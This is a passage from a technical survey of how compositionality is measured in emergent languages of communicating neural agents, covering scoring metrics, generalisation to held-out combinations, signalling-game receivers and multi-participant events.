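Korbak and colleagues tested seven scores on nine languages that they had constructed for objects with 25 colours and 25 shapes. Seven of the languages follow a rule:

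| Language | How it forms a message |
| --- | --- |
| **Trivial** | one symbol for each colour and one for each shape |
| **Order-sensitive** | the same symbols for colours and shapes, told apart by position |
| **Negation** | a circle is "not box", and colour has its own symbol |
| **Context-sensitive** | only the attributes that matter in the round |
| **Entangled** | the difference and the sum of the colour and shape numbers |
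| **Rotated** | similar to entangled, with axes turned by 45 degrees |
| **Diagonal** | the sum of the two numbers, then the position among objects with that sum |

The other two languages are baselines. In the holistic language, every object has its own arbitrary label, while in the random language two objects can share a label.

Almost all the scores rated the trivial language high and the baselines low. Topographic similarity, both kinds of disentanglement, context independence and conflict count rated only the simplest of the six non-trivial languages, such as negation and order-sensitivity, as compositional. Conflict count measures how often a symbol in a given position appears without its usual meaning. Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that rated all six as compositional. The seventh measure, a new receiver's accuracy on held-out objects, was low for five of the six.

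This success depended on the composition function. Korbak and colleagues used the linear function s₁ ∘ s₂ = As₁ + Bs₂, where the program learns the matrices A and B. Simple addition gave similar results. A small neural network was too flexible and rebuilt even the random and holistic languages with little error, which is the problem with Frege's principle in practice.

The result for the entangled language may not apply to D, because D's numbers wrap round, so that 3 becomes 0. In the example that Korbak and colleagues print, with five colours and five shapes, they never do. This makes reconstruction by addition possible. If o and p are the numbers of the two attributes, a program can give each possible first symbol s the score

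2s(o − p) − s²,

which is highest when s = o − p. The score is the sum of a part that depends on o and a part that depends on p. D is just as predictable, but its wrapping rules this out, as we saw. A low reconstruction error is thus good evidence of structure if the composition function is simple, while a high error shows only that this function doesn't fit.

*Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, a 2024 conference abstract by Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le, states that nobody has empirically evaluated the common metrics. This overlooks the test by Korbak and colleagues, but the abstract's plan goes further. It describes a set of grammars that range from barely to highly compositional, including some with ambiguous words and some with case marking, where part of a word shows its role in the sentence.

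### Synonyms, homonyms and free word order

Human languages often have several words for one thing, several meanings for one word and more than one word order. Bailey and colleagues compare "My dog is large" with "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same but have few letters in common. In "I approached the bank", "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money. Such variation lowers most scores even when listeners have no trouble combining the words.

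Suppose we give A two words for each animal or fruit and let the sender pick one at random. The receiver needs nine dictionary entries instead of six but can still decode every message. "Rat big" and "rat eaten" are now two edits apart whenever the sender picks different words for "rat", so topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.77. Positional disentanglement falls to 0.81 because the choice between synonyms adds entropy to the first symbol without adding information about the object. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement falls to 0.66.

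In language B, the symbol 0 is a homonym that means "rat" in first place and "big" in second. This is enough to lower context independence to 0.6 and bag-of-symbols disentanglement to 0. Language C shows how free word order affects topographic similarity and positional disentanglement.

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, argues that these scores measure regularity rather than compositionality. The argument builds on work that Conklin published with Kenny Smith in 2023, and proposes measuring variation separately. The four measures start from the probability of each symbol in each position, given one part of the meaning, such as "the subject is Ollie":

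- **Synonymy** is H(symbol | meaning) / log(number of symbols), at the position where it is lowest.
- **Homonymy** is H(meaning | symbol) / log(number of meanings), again at the position where it is lowest.
- **Word-order freedom** averages the synonymy entropies over all the values of an attribute, position by position, and then takes the lowest position. It is low if the attribute always has the same place in the message.
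- **Entanglement** compares these averages for two attributes and is high if both attributes use the same positions.

For entanglement, let F_i be the list of average entropies for attribute i, with one number per position. The measure is

1 − max|F_i − F_j| / max(F_i, F_j),

averaged over all pairs of attributes. All four measures run from 0 for no variation to 1 for the most.

Conklin trained agents to describe 15,625 situations such as "Ollie loves Osgood", using messages of up to six symbols. Each row for trained agents is an average over 20 runs:

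| | Synonymy | Homonymy | Freedom | Entanglement | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Regular artificial code** | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| **Small networks** | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| **Large networks** | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| **Random code** | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

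The large networks' codes are almost random by the older scores. They are about a third of the way from random to regular by the measures of variation, except for entanglement, where they are closer to random. Larger networks had more variable codes, which Conklin compares to the idea that people with less memory make a language more regular.

Conklin concludes that neural agents reliably develop compositional codes, but with variation. This assumes that agents can describe new combinations only if their code is compositional. D makes this doubtful if "compositional" means having a word for each part, since a receiver could decode new combinations in D by arithmetic. One of the most variable codes of the small networks provides better evidence. In that code, verbs mostly affected the start of the message, subjects the middle and objects the end, although individual words didn't always follow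 the pattern.

The new measures don't fully separate the kinds of variation they are named after. C has exactly one word for each object and property, but its synonymy is 0.69 because each word can appear in two positions. Its freedom is also 0.69, and its entanglement is 1. D scores 1 on all three. We therefore can't tell from these scores that C has words and D does not, which we need to know to find predicates.

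Other papers point out limits of these measures. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of languages that people and large language models develop together, reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom because topographic similarity doesn't account for variable word order. *A compressive-expressive communication framework for compositional representations* also reports the measures, but argues that they capture too narrow a kind of regularity, especially when there are far more possible messages than situations.

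### One name, several formulas

Scores from different papers are often not comparable even when they have the same name. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) divides by the largest mutual information instead of the entropy when computing positional disentanglement. With this formula, the version of A with synonyms scores 1 instead of 0.81, because random choices between synonyms no longer lower its score. However, E's score also rises, from 0.07 to 0.17.

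The same paper measures the distance between meanings by adding up the differences in each property, so a change from the lowest to the highest value counts for more than a change to the next value. This makes sense for weight or size but not for a list of animals.

The highest possible topographic similarity also varies. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) has language models use a small alphabet to describe strings of letters. In one regular code, *zjvx* becomes *ggm mgm gmm mmm*, with three symbols for each letter. Changing one letter of the object can change one, two or three symbols of the message, so even a perfect code doesn't preserve the order of the distances. The researchers therefore calculate the topographic similarity of the perfect code for the same objects and report an invented code's score as a fraction of it.

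This correction would help in Conklin's experiment, where the regular code scores only 0.62 and the small networks score 0.21, about a third as much. The correction makes comparisons between experiments fairer but doesn't change the ranking of codes within one experiment.

### Topographic similarity plus new combinations

In May 2026, Bailey and colleagues recommended that researchers adopt topographic similarity and success on new combinations as standard measures. Each already appears in 26 of the studies they survey. They recommend these two mainly because, as far as they know, no other measures have worked when the attributes are uncertain. They consider reconstruction methods the most direct and reliable, but these methods require knowing both the concepts in each input and the order in which to combine them. For example, for a red ball on a brown table, someone has to specify that "red"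 belongs with "ball" and that the ball is on the table.

The recommendation is sensible, but it leaves several problems. To calculate topographic similarity for photographs without labels, we need another measure of how similar two photographs are. Two studies in the survey used distances from a pretrained vision network and found that topographic similarity poorly predicted success on new inputs. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to represent the images differently from the vision network, as in Bouchacourt and Baroni's experiment, and propose using the agents' internal vectors instead. But agents that distinguish photographs by their lighting could then get a high score for describing the lighting consistently. The score would show that the code matches what the agents represent, but not that they have a word for a property such as "rotten".

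Bailey and colleagues also want to extend topographic similarity to a family of scores that use different distances. They suggest Jaccard similarity for languages with free word order. It divides the number of distinct symbols that two messages share by the number that occur in either. With this measure, C's score rises from 0.58 to 1, but B's falls from 1 to 0.50 because *0 1* for "rat eaten" and *1 0* for "cat big" contain the same symbols. A researcher who doesn't know how the agents use order would have to try several distances, and each extra distance gives arbitrary codes another chance to score well. Comparing the best score with the best score for shuffled messages would reduce this problem.

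Topographic similarity also describes only the sender's messages, while success on new combinations depends on the receiver too. This is a reason to report both, but it doesn't explain how to interpret a high score on one and a low score on the other, which could happen with a code like D.

Researchers can also train agents to score well. Bailey and colleagues mention an experiment in which Vithanage and colleagues added an approximation of topographic similarity to the training loss. This may help produce regular codes, but a high score is then no evidence that the regularity arose from the task.

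### Can a score tell an argument from a predicate?

None of the attribute-level scores can show whether "rat" is the argument and "big" the predicate, or the other way round. Topographic similarity counts how many attributes differ, regardless of which. The disentanglement scores use the most informative attribute, whichever it is. Context independence, residual entropy and Conklin's four measures average over attributes or pairs of attributes. Swapping the object and property columns in the experimenter's list would not change any of these scores.

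We could report results for each attribute separately, and might find that words for objects are more consistent or usually come first. But such a difference could easily have another cause, such as there being more objects than properties. In Conklin's experiment, verbs tended to come first in the code described above, even though the agents received subject, verb and object as three equivalent lists of values and nothing in their task made the verb a relation between the other two.

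Reconstruction methods can treat the parts differently. Korbak and colleagues' linear function has one matrix for each part, and Mu and Goodman's networks receive the messages in a certain order, but in both cases the experimenter decides which part goes where. Swapping the inputs to AND also doesn't change its meaning. An operation like "biggest" is more promising, because it needs a set of objects to work on. If messages about "biggest apple" and "biggest rat" followed a learnable rule that failed when we swapped the two inputs, this would be evidence that the inputs have different roles in the code. This evidence would still not show whether a message means "the biggest apple" or "the apple is the biggest".

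Grammars come closer to distinguishing words for objects from words for properties. In *Categorial Grammar Induction as a Compositionality Measure for Emergent Languages*, Ueda, Ishii and colleagues (2022) derive a categorial grammar from pairs of messages and meanings. In such a grammar, each word has a category that shows what it combines with. "Rat" could have the category N, for a noun, and "big" the category S\N, for a word that follows a noun to form a sentence. The researchers' measures correlate with topographic similarity, and they argue that the grammars reveal more about a code's structure.

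For A, however, an equally good grammar would make "big" the basic word and "rat" the word that combines with it. Both grammars generate the same nine messages with the same meanings. If the experimenter writes these meanings as big(rat), the program will probably prefer the grammar with "rat" as the basic word, but the distinction then comes from the notation. Jakubauskaitė and colleagues plan to include case marking, which would give more direct evidence if agents invented it. A marker on every word for an object would separate these words from words for properties within the code itself. But it would show only that there are two classes of words, not which class the agents use to say something about the other.

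To find that out, we would have to look at what the receiver does. In the hypothetical kitchen with three animals, we could replace "hungry" with "wet" in the message "rat hungry" and check that the receiver dries the rat and leaves the others alone. Replacing "rat" with "cat" should make it feed the cat instead. If both replacements worked for every animal and every state, the messages would have one part that selects a thing and another that changes what the receiver believes about it. A score that uses only messages and lists of attributes can't replace this test.

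## Understanding combinations not met in training

Most researchers test whether agents can communicate about combinations missing from training, rather than changing words in a message. For example, agents might train on "rat big" and "cat eaten" and then be tested on "rat eaten". This is a held-out combination, because both parts appeared in training but never together. The sender has to produce a message that is new to both agents, and the receiver has to interpret it. This tests for systematicity, which means that anyone who understands some combinations of known words also understands new ones.

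A receiver would need more than two training pairs to understand a new combination such as "rat eaten". In the code with separate words and a fixed order, "rat big" is *k x* and "cat eaten" is *n y*. A receiver trained only on these pairs could not tell whether *k* means "rat" or "big". If it also sees *k z* for "rat near" and *t y* for "apple eaten", it can work out that *k* means "rat" and *y* means "eaten", so *k y* must mean "rat eaten".

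Researchers usually choose the held-out combinations at random. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* instead uses a Latin square, which leaves out one combination from each row and column of the table of objects. With three objects and three properties, we could leave out "rat eaten", "cat near" and "apple big". Every object and every property would then appear in two training pairs.

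### Larger worlds make the test easier

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues tested this with a reconstruction game that used two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The agents trained on a random 90 per cent of the combinations and then had to communicate the other 10 per cent. The researchers counted only pairs of agents that got more than 99.9 per cent of the training combinations right, so failure on new combinations could not be due to failure to learn the game.

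When inputs had two attributes with 10 possible values each, the agents got no new combinations right, even when the networks were much smaller than usual. With 100 values per attribute, many pairs of agents got almost all of them right. Across all settings, the rank correlation between the number of possible inputs and accuracy on new combinations was 0.86. It made no significant difference whether the number of inputs was large because there were many attributes or because each attribute had many values.

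Larger worlds also provide more training examples, so Chaabouni and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 combinations drawn from worlds of different sizes:

| Values per attribute | Share of combinations drawn | Average training partners per value | Accuracy on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **100** | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| **140** | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| **200** | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

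The number of examples was the same each time, but accuracy fell as each value appeared with fewer other values. A property that occurs with many different objects gives the agents more evidence that it is a separate element. Similarly, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that, for neural networks in general, more data and larger models are enough for compositional generalization if training covers the range of tasks well.

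This makes failures in small worlds, such as Kottur and colleagues' world of 64 objects, harder to interpret. Regularly replacing both agents is an alternative to using a large world, and it worked in Ren and colleagues' world, which also had 64 objects.

In worlds with at least 625 objects, the agents also needed more possible messages than objects to learn the game, on average about six times as many. A code with one symbol per value in a fixed order would need only one message per object, so the successful agents had not found the most compact solution.

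### High accuracy with low scores

Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents with more compositional codes are more accurate on new combinations, as we would expect if their success comes from having reusable words. They measured compositionality with topographic similarity and both kinds of disentanglement. At least one of these scores correlated significantly with accuracy in only four of 141 settings.

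This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass the threshold used. The tests would usually have missed a moderate relationship. Kaszyński's *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between positional disentanglement and accuracy on held-out combinations across 80 runs of one setting. Accuracy was only slightly higher in runs with high disentanglement (79.3 per cent) than in the rest (75.9 per cent).

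A code can score low on positional disentanglement or topographic similarity and still work well on new combinations. In the setting with two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols, codes with over 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on positional disentanglement, 90 per cent also had an accuracy above 80 per cent on new combinations. The share was 50 per cent for codes that scored above 0.5 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and 11 per cent for those that did so on topographic similarity. These figures pool worlds of very different sizes, so they partly reflect which worlds tend to produce high scores.

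The scores predicted much better how well a new receiver would learn the code. The researchers took pairs that had got at least 80 per cent of new combinations right, froze the sender and trained a new receiver from scratch. With a receiver like the original one, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with learning speed and 0.80 with accuracy on new combinations. With a different type of network, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. The correlations also tended to be weaker for long messages, and some disappeared with 12 symbols.

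A likely reason for the contrast is that the original sender and receiver learned together, so each could adapt to the other's peculiarities. A new receiver must learn the code as it is. This agrees with Li and Bowling's finding that receivers learn regular codes faster, and extends it to codes that agents invented themselves.

### Is the missing correlation a fault of the scores?

The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) attributes the lack of correlation between topographic similarity and accuracy to a flaw in that measure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two disentanglement scores didn't correlate with accuracy either. Conklin's objection that such scores measure regularity rather than compositionality applies to all three.

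Conklin's experiments also suggest that the relationship between a code's regularity and success on new combinations changes during training. Early on, agents with more regular codes did much better on new combinations, but this effect later faded. Conklin concludes that a code has to be regular enough to extend to new cases, and that further regularity brings little benefit. None of the codes came close to full regularity, though, so the relationship might return among codes that do.

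Accuracy also depends on how the test combinations are chosen. On randomly held-out combinations, Conklin's agents scored about 97.5 per cent regardless of network size, which leaves little variation in accuracy for any score to explain. Conklin therefore added a harder test, in which the combinations differ as much as possible from those in training while the individual parts are about equally common in both. Average accuracy on this test was between 73 and 82 per cent.

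### The same code on three tasks

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote two languages themselves and trained only the receiver, so they knew exactly how each message worked. The languages described two attributes with 31 values each. The disentangled language worked like code B for rats, cats and apples, and the entangled language like code D.

The receiver had to produce two numbers, and the tasks differed in which numbers were right:

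- **Recover the input.** The answers are the two original values.
- **Linear task.** Each answer is a different mixture of the two values, computed as A·i + b mod 31, where i is the input, A is a matrix of whole numbers and b is a fixed pair of numbers.
- **Entangled task.** The answers are the difference and the sum of the values, exactly as in the entangled language.

The test used a random fifth of the combinations. The table gives averages over 20 runs for two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. It shows how many epochs (passes through the training data) the receiver took to stop making mistakes on that data.

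| Task | Language | LSTM: epochs | LSTM: test accuracy | GRU: epochs | GRU: test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Recover the input** | disentangled | 5.3 | 0.97 | 5.6 | 0.97 |
| | entangled | 20.1 | 0.08 | 37.2 | 0.10 |
| **Linear** | disentangled | 30.0 | 0.00 | 94.0 | 0.00 |
| | entangled | 26.6 | 0.00 | 91.5 | 0.00 |
| **Entangled** | disentangled | 20.1 | 0.06 | 57.4 | 0.06 |
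| | entangled | 5.5 | 0.97 | 5.7 | 0.97 |

The results for the first and last tasks are almost opposite. A receiver does well when each symbol gives it one of the answers, and badly when it has to combine the symbols by arithmetic. On the linear task, neither language helps. The benefit of separate words for the original attributes therefore depends on whether the task requires the receiver to output those attributes.

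The table also shows that a network can fail to learn the rule behind a code. The arithmetic of the entangled language covers every new combination, but these receivers got at least 90 per cent of the new messages wrong, even though they had learned all of the roughly 770 training messages perfectly.

In a second experiment, the receiver had to recover a point's position from its coordinates, given either on the original axes or, in the entangled language, on axes turned by 45 degrees. An LSTM learned both languages about equally fast and was about equally accurate on new points, because the last layer of such a network can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy the coordinates.

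Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers might stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for properties such as fast learning and success on new inputs. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, accept the experimental result but not this suggestion. They argue that the same elements recur in ordinary life and matter for many tasks, which is why many languages have a word for water but none for "water and the wind is blowing". This is a good reply for household robots, which would need "eaten" for shopping, cleaning and cooking, but would hardly ever need the difference between an animal's number and a property's number.

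Because the languages were fixed, the experiment doesn't show which codes agents would invent. It also doesn't explain why codes with low disentanglement scores succeeded in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues. Their agents had to recover the input, the task on which the entangled language did badly. The networks and worlds differed in size, but the gap between 8 per cent and over 98 per cent is large. The invented codes were probably entangled in ways that suited the receiver, since the two agents learned together. Such codes and the fixed entangled language could both have low disentanglement scores.

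### A rare value

Auersperger and Pecina also object that randomly chosen test combinations are too easy. In a world with two attributes of 100 values each, an ordinary value appears with about 90 partners in training. They made the value 0 rare by including it in the training data only in the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 combinations with a 0 formed the strict test. They held out a random 10 per cent of the combinations without a 0 as an ordinary test.

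They compared the networks that Chaabouni and colleagues had used with networks whose modified attention mechanism had helped on similar tests elsewhere. Attention lets a network focus on different parts of a sequence at each step. Each type had 20 runs:

| | Original networks | Modified networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accuracy, ordinary test** | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| **Accuracy, strict test** | 0.00 | 0.42 |
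| **Positional disentanglement** | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| **Topographic similarity** | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| **Bag-of-symbols disentanglement** | 0.67 | 0.11 |

No run that scored low on both positional disentanglement and topographic similarity did well on the strict test, but many runs that scored high on these measures also failed it. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues had suggested.

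The evidence for "necessary" is limited, because the networks with higher scores also had the modified attention. The modification could have raised the scores and the accuracy separately. Comparing runs of one network type with a wide range of scores would be more informative.

The errors also suggest that the strict test measures how well agents learn a rare word rather than how well they combine words. When the agents made an error, they usually got the ordinary value right and the 0 wrong, and they kept mistaking the 0 for the same other value. If "piano" were the rare object, they would understand "wet" in "piano wet" but always take the piano for a table. In most runs, the agents were consistently right or consistently wrong about 0 in each position, so accuracy was close to 1, 0.5 or 0. The agents that failed could use a familiar word in a new combination, but they had not learned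 the rare word from two examples in each position.

Auersperger and Pecina acknowledge that one or two examples may be too few for a neural network, and reply that people can learn from so few. It is reasonable to expect this of a useful language, since a household robot would have to talk about a new gadget after seeing it once or twice. But a score of zero on this test is not evidence that agents lack reusable words for everything else.

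### Red dress, *rouge* dress

Most of the attention so far has gone to the sender's code. Even if the sender combines words in a regular way, the receiver could treat each message as a single unit. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that receivers in standard signalling games do this, and that structure in the signals therefore does not produce systematicity.

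Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, attributes the objection to LaCroix and Michael Franke and illustrates it with Jeffrey Barrett's two-sender game, which Skyrms also describes. In the game, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and the other signals the colour. The receiver learns by trial and error, using a separate urn of balls for each pair of signals. Each ball stands for one of the four possible acts. The receiver draws a ball to choose an act and, if the act is right, adds another ball of the same kind.

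Suppose the second sender says *rouge* instead of "red". A person who knows no French would still understand from "*rouge* dress" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver learns nothing from the phrase, because it has no urn for this pair and never stored anything about "dress" alone.

Identifying one of four equally common outfits takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and half of the messages contain the new word. The standard receiver loses both bits from each of these messages, or 1 bit on average across all messages. A receiver that understood the words separately would lose only the bit for colour, or half a bit on average. Freeborn's simulations came close to both values.

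Freeborn proposes two receivers that can keep the half bit. The minimalist receiver has an urn for each single word. After a success with "red dress", it adds a ball for that outfit to the urn for "red" and to the urn for "dress". In the long run, half the balls in the "red" urn are for the red dress and half for the red suit, while the "dress" urn is split between the red and the blue dress. If the receiver simply averages the two urns, it picks the red dress half the time and each of the other two outfits a quarter of the time. It therefore needs a rule that favours the leading option, such as giving each act j a probability of

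exp(x_j/T) / Σ_i exp(x_i/T),

where x_j is the act's share of the balls and T is a temperature. With T = 0.05, the red dress gets about 99 per cent.

The generalist receiver keeps track of single words, pairs of words and the acts that went with them, which amounts to learning the whole joint distribution. It chooses its act based on the complete message. Freeborn reports that it reaches a perfect code as often as the standard receiver, and considers this an advantage over the minimalist receiver.

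Storing all this information is not enough for partial understanding, which also depends on how the receiver treats unfamiliar words. If the generalist gives every act the same starting weight after "*rouge* dress", it loses almost a full bit, like the standard receiver. If it instead assumes that the new word is statistically independent of the others, "dress" keeps its old meaning and the generalist loses only half a bit.

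Freeborn considers the objection that these receivers have the solution built in, and replies that they could also learn other logical operations, such as exclusive "or". This is true of the generalist but not of the minimalist. Exclusive "or" requires one act for a red dress or a blue suit, and another for a blue dress or a red suit. The minimalist can't learn this because it only adds up separate contributions from the two words, and addition fails here for the same reason that it couldn't rebuild code D. Its design therefore does favour codes in which each word makes its own contribution.

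### Replacing a word is a different test

Freeborn's test replaces one word, whereas a held-out test combines two known words for the first time. We can work out what the minimalist would do if the professor had never worn a red dress during training. The "red" urn would contain almost only balls for the red suit, and the "dress" urn almost only balls for the blue dress. Given "red dress", the receiver would pick one of these two outfits, both wrong. The generalist would never have met the pair "red dress", and if it fell back on the single words, it would face the same tie between the red suit and the blue dress.

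Both receivers fail because their four acts are unrelated, so nothing connects the act for a red dress with the acts for other red things or other dresses. The neural receivers in the experiments above have one set of outputs for each attribute, so training on "blue dress" can teach them to link "dress" to the output for dresses whatever the colour. To understand a new combination, a receiver must respond to each word separately and combine parts into an answer. In reconstruction games, the designer provides the ability to combine parts.

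Shuffling symbols is the closest equivalent of Freeborn's test for neural agents. Chaabouni and colleagues tried it on two codes that had both reached over 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations. When they shuffled the first of three symbols among messages, the receiver still got both attributes right 61 per cent of the time in the code with positional disentanglement of 0.70, but only 6 per cent of the time in the code with 0.05. With just one symbol left in place, the second code's receiver identified each attribute at most 8 per cent of the time, so it could infer almost nothing from part of a message even though it understood new combinations.

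In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński set the symbol in one position to zero, because a shuffled symbol can mislead the receiver as well as withhold information. Accuracy on the property encoded in that position fell by about 15 percentage points, while accuracy on the other properties fell by less than 3. This is good evidence that the receiver used the positions separately, which success on new combinations alone would not show.

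### What success and failure show

Success on new combinations is evidence that agents share a rule for combining words only if agents that use a single label for each whole object would fail. In Kaszyński's game, the senders watched balls roll down a ramp and bounce, and the receiver had to decide which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction. In a control version, each sender had only a single symbol with 25 possible values, so it could not use separate words for the two properties. This version still scored 71.2 per cent on new combinations, compared with 79.3 per cent for the runs with disentangled codes, probably because a sender can use the label of a similar ball and the receiver will often still compare the balls correctly.

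This shortcut doesn't work when agents have to reconstruct unordered values exactly. A label for "rat big" or "cat eaten" gets at least one part of "rat eaten" wrong, so high accuracy in such a game shows that the agents share some rule that extends beyond their examples. The rule doesn't have to use a word for each part, as the code with disentanglement of 0.05 illustrates.

Agents may fail on new combinations because the world is too small or one value is too rare. The sender may also have a regular code for familiar combinations but depart from it for new ones, as Kuciński and colleagues observed, or the receiver may misread a regular message. Auersperger and Pecina tested the sender and receiver separately on hand-written messages. On the strict test, the original type of sender scored 83 per cent and the original type of receiver 44 per cent. Reducing the receiver's hidden layer from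 500 to 100 units raised its score to 81 per cent, so part of the problem was that the network was large enough to memorise.

A researcher who has identified the words for "rat" and "eaten" in an invented code could combine them and give the message to the receiver. If the receiver understands this message but not the sender's own message for "rat eaten", the code has reusable words that the sender failed to use.

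## From one property of one object to events with several participants

"Rat hungry" describes the state of one animal, while "A rat is eating the cat" describes an event with two animals, and swapping them changes the event. Baroni thinks a protolanguage could do without words for such relations. Each participant would get its own one-place predicate, so the agents would say "rat eating" and then immediately "cat eaten". The receiver would have to infer from context that both phrases describe the same event.

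Baroni treats time and cause in a similar way. In "rat hungry, rat eating", the cause comes before the effect, and the repeated noun suggests that both parts describe the same rat. He expects such strategies to fail at some level of complexity, but thinks agents can express a lot with them before then.

### Two rats and two cats

Describing each object separately can leave out who is doing what to whom. Suppose a grey rat and a brown rat are each eating a different cat, one black and one white. The agents could say that the grey rat is eating, the brown rat is eating, the black cat is being eaten and the white cat is being eaten. All four statements are true whichever rat is eating which cat. The two-place predicate Eat(x, y) pairs each eater with its victim, while Eating(x) and Eaten(y) only list the eaters and the victims. With n rats and n cats, those lists fit n! possible pairings, which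 is 6 for three of each and 24 for four.

The agents could fix this by grouping the statements, with "grey rat eating, black cat eaten" first and the other pair second. But the statement about the black cat then falls between two statements about rats, so the receiver needs a small piece of grammar that context doesn't supply, either a rule that the eater comes first or a rule that a pause separates events.

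Repeating a noun can also mislead. If there is only one cat, "dog chasing, cat chased, cat chasing, rat chased" describes a dog chasing a cat that is chasing a rat. If there are two cats, it could describe two separate chases.

Splitting relations also takes more words. For eight actions with two participants each, a language that splits them needs 16 predicates, while a language with one word per action and a marker for the participant acted on needs only nine words. When relations are split, a receiver that has learned "chasing" can't work out "chased" unless the two words are related.

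Many household messages are useful without specifying who did what to whom. If two children have eaten an apple and a peanut bar, an agent that does the shopping only needs to know that both are gone. But if one child is allergic to peanuts, an agent that looks after the children needs to know which child ate which. A game can therefore reward agents for expressing who did what to whom only if the right response depends on it.

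### Instructions with an action, a place and an addressee

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018), agents move around a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal made up of an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a landmark and the agent that should act, which may be a different agent. They all share the reward, so an agent whose goal involves another agent has to communicate that goal to it. At every time step, each agent can send one of 20 symbols to all the others. Each agent sees the plane from a randomly rotated viewpoint, which rules out words like "left".

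To discourage synonyms, Mordatch and Abbeel added a reward for using symbols that are already common. For each use of symbol k it is the logarithm of

n_k / (α + n − 1),

where n_k is how often the agents have used symbol k, n is how often they have used any symbol, and α is a constant. If α is 1, a symbol that makes up half of all use costs 0.69 each time, and one that makes up a hundredth costs 4.6. Simply giving the agents fewer symbols worked less well, because training got stuck in codes that mixed up different concepts.

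The agents developed separate symbols for actions and landmarks. When there were three agents, they also developed symbols for addressees. In one example, the red agent sent the symbols for "go to", "red" and "blue agent", and the blue agent sent the symbols for "red agent", "green" and "look at". Three actions, three landmarks and three agents make 27 possible instructions, which the agents can express with nine words. The average test reward was −0.39, compared with −0.92 for agents that couldn't communicate and headed for the middle of all the landmarks.

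As the example shows, the order of the words varied. This made no difference because the red agent and the red landmark had different symbols, so each word already showed its role. Mordatch and Abbeel compare this to case marking. The comparison is loose, because case marking lets the same noun appear in different roles. In this game a landmark can never act and an agent can never be a destination, so the two can't swap roles as the rat and the cat can. Bosc and Vincent also object that real events don't always have the same number and types of participants.

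The agents had no way to tell similar participants apart either. When two landmarks had the same colour, the sender named the colour and the receiver went to the point halfway between them.

### Hiding participants from the receiver

Bosc and Vincent took their events from the proto-role dataset, in which people annotated English sentences. For "the company sold a portion of secured notes", the dataset gives the relation SELL.01 and two participants. Each participant has a role and scores for 18 features, such as whether it caused the event and whether it chose to be involved. Bosc and Vincent kept the three most common roles: AGENT for the participant that acts, PATIENT for the one acted on, and MISC for a mixture that includes instruments and beneficiaries.

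The networks receive each participant only as a list of scores, without words like "company" or "notes", so "technology stocks" and "a portion of secured notes" are the same entity to them.

In each round, both agents see the relation, and the program hides one or more participants from the receiver. The sender knows which ones are hidden, and the receiver has to reconstruct their features and roles. An event with two participants allows three rounds, because the program can hide the first, the second or both. An event with three participants allows seven. Bosc and Vincent compare this to someone who sees a broken window and asks who broke it. The answer can be just "John" because both people can see the window.

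The sender pays for each symbol, which gives it a reason to leave out what the receiver can already see. At first this made the messages collapse to nothing early in training, so Bosc and Vincent softened the penalty. For a message of length |m| it is

λ|m| if |m| > n_min and the reconstruction loss is below τ, and 0 otherwise.

The weight λ ranged from 0.1 to 10, and n_min was 1 or 2. In some runs τ was 5, so the penalty applied only once the receiver had become fairly accurate (the average loss with empty messages was 18.6). The other runs had no threshold.

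Messages about one, two and three hidden participants averaged 4.19, 5.24 and 5.89 symbols, respectively. Without the penalty, every message had the maximum length. A message about one hidden participant is comparable to a noun phrase, and a message about two to a sentence without its verb, so Bosc and Vincent had both phrases and sentences to compare.

Bosc and Vincent compared two kinds of networks. The object-centred kind combines a participant's 18 features into one vector, while the flat kind keeps a separate vector for every feature, so two participants take 36 vectors. They suspected that agents need to perceive objects as wholes before they can develop phrases for them. They cite the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who imagined a language that treats a bottle floating into a cave and the cave's mouth as one thing, and argued that no real language would do this.

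The object-centred networks also process a feature in the same way whatever the participant's role, whereas the flat networks have to learn it separately for each role. The comparison therefore can't show whether the difference in results comes from grouping features or from processing them the same way in every role.

Bosc and Vincent trained 136 pairs of agents with randomly chosen settings. They discarded runs whose messages averaged fewer than 1 or more than 6 symbols, which left 100. The table shows the reconstruction loss for test events, where lower is better. In the unusual events, the program drew participants, roles and relations independently, so they appeared in combinations that may never occur in real sentences.

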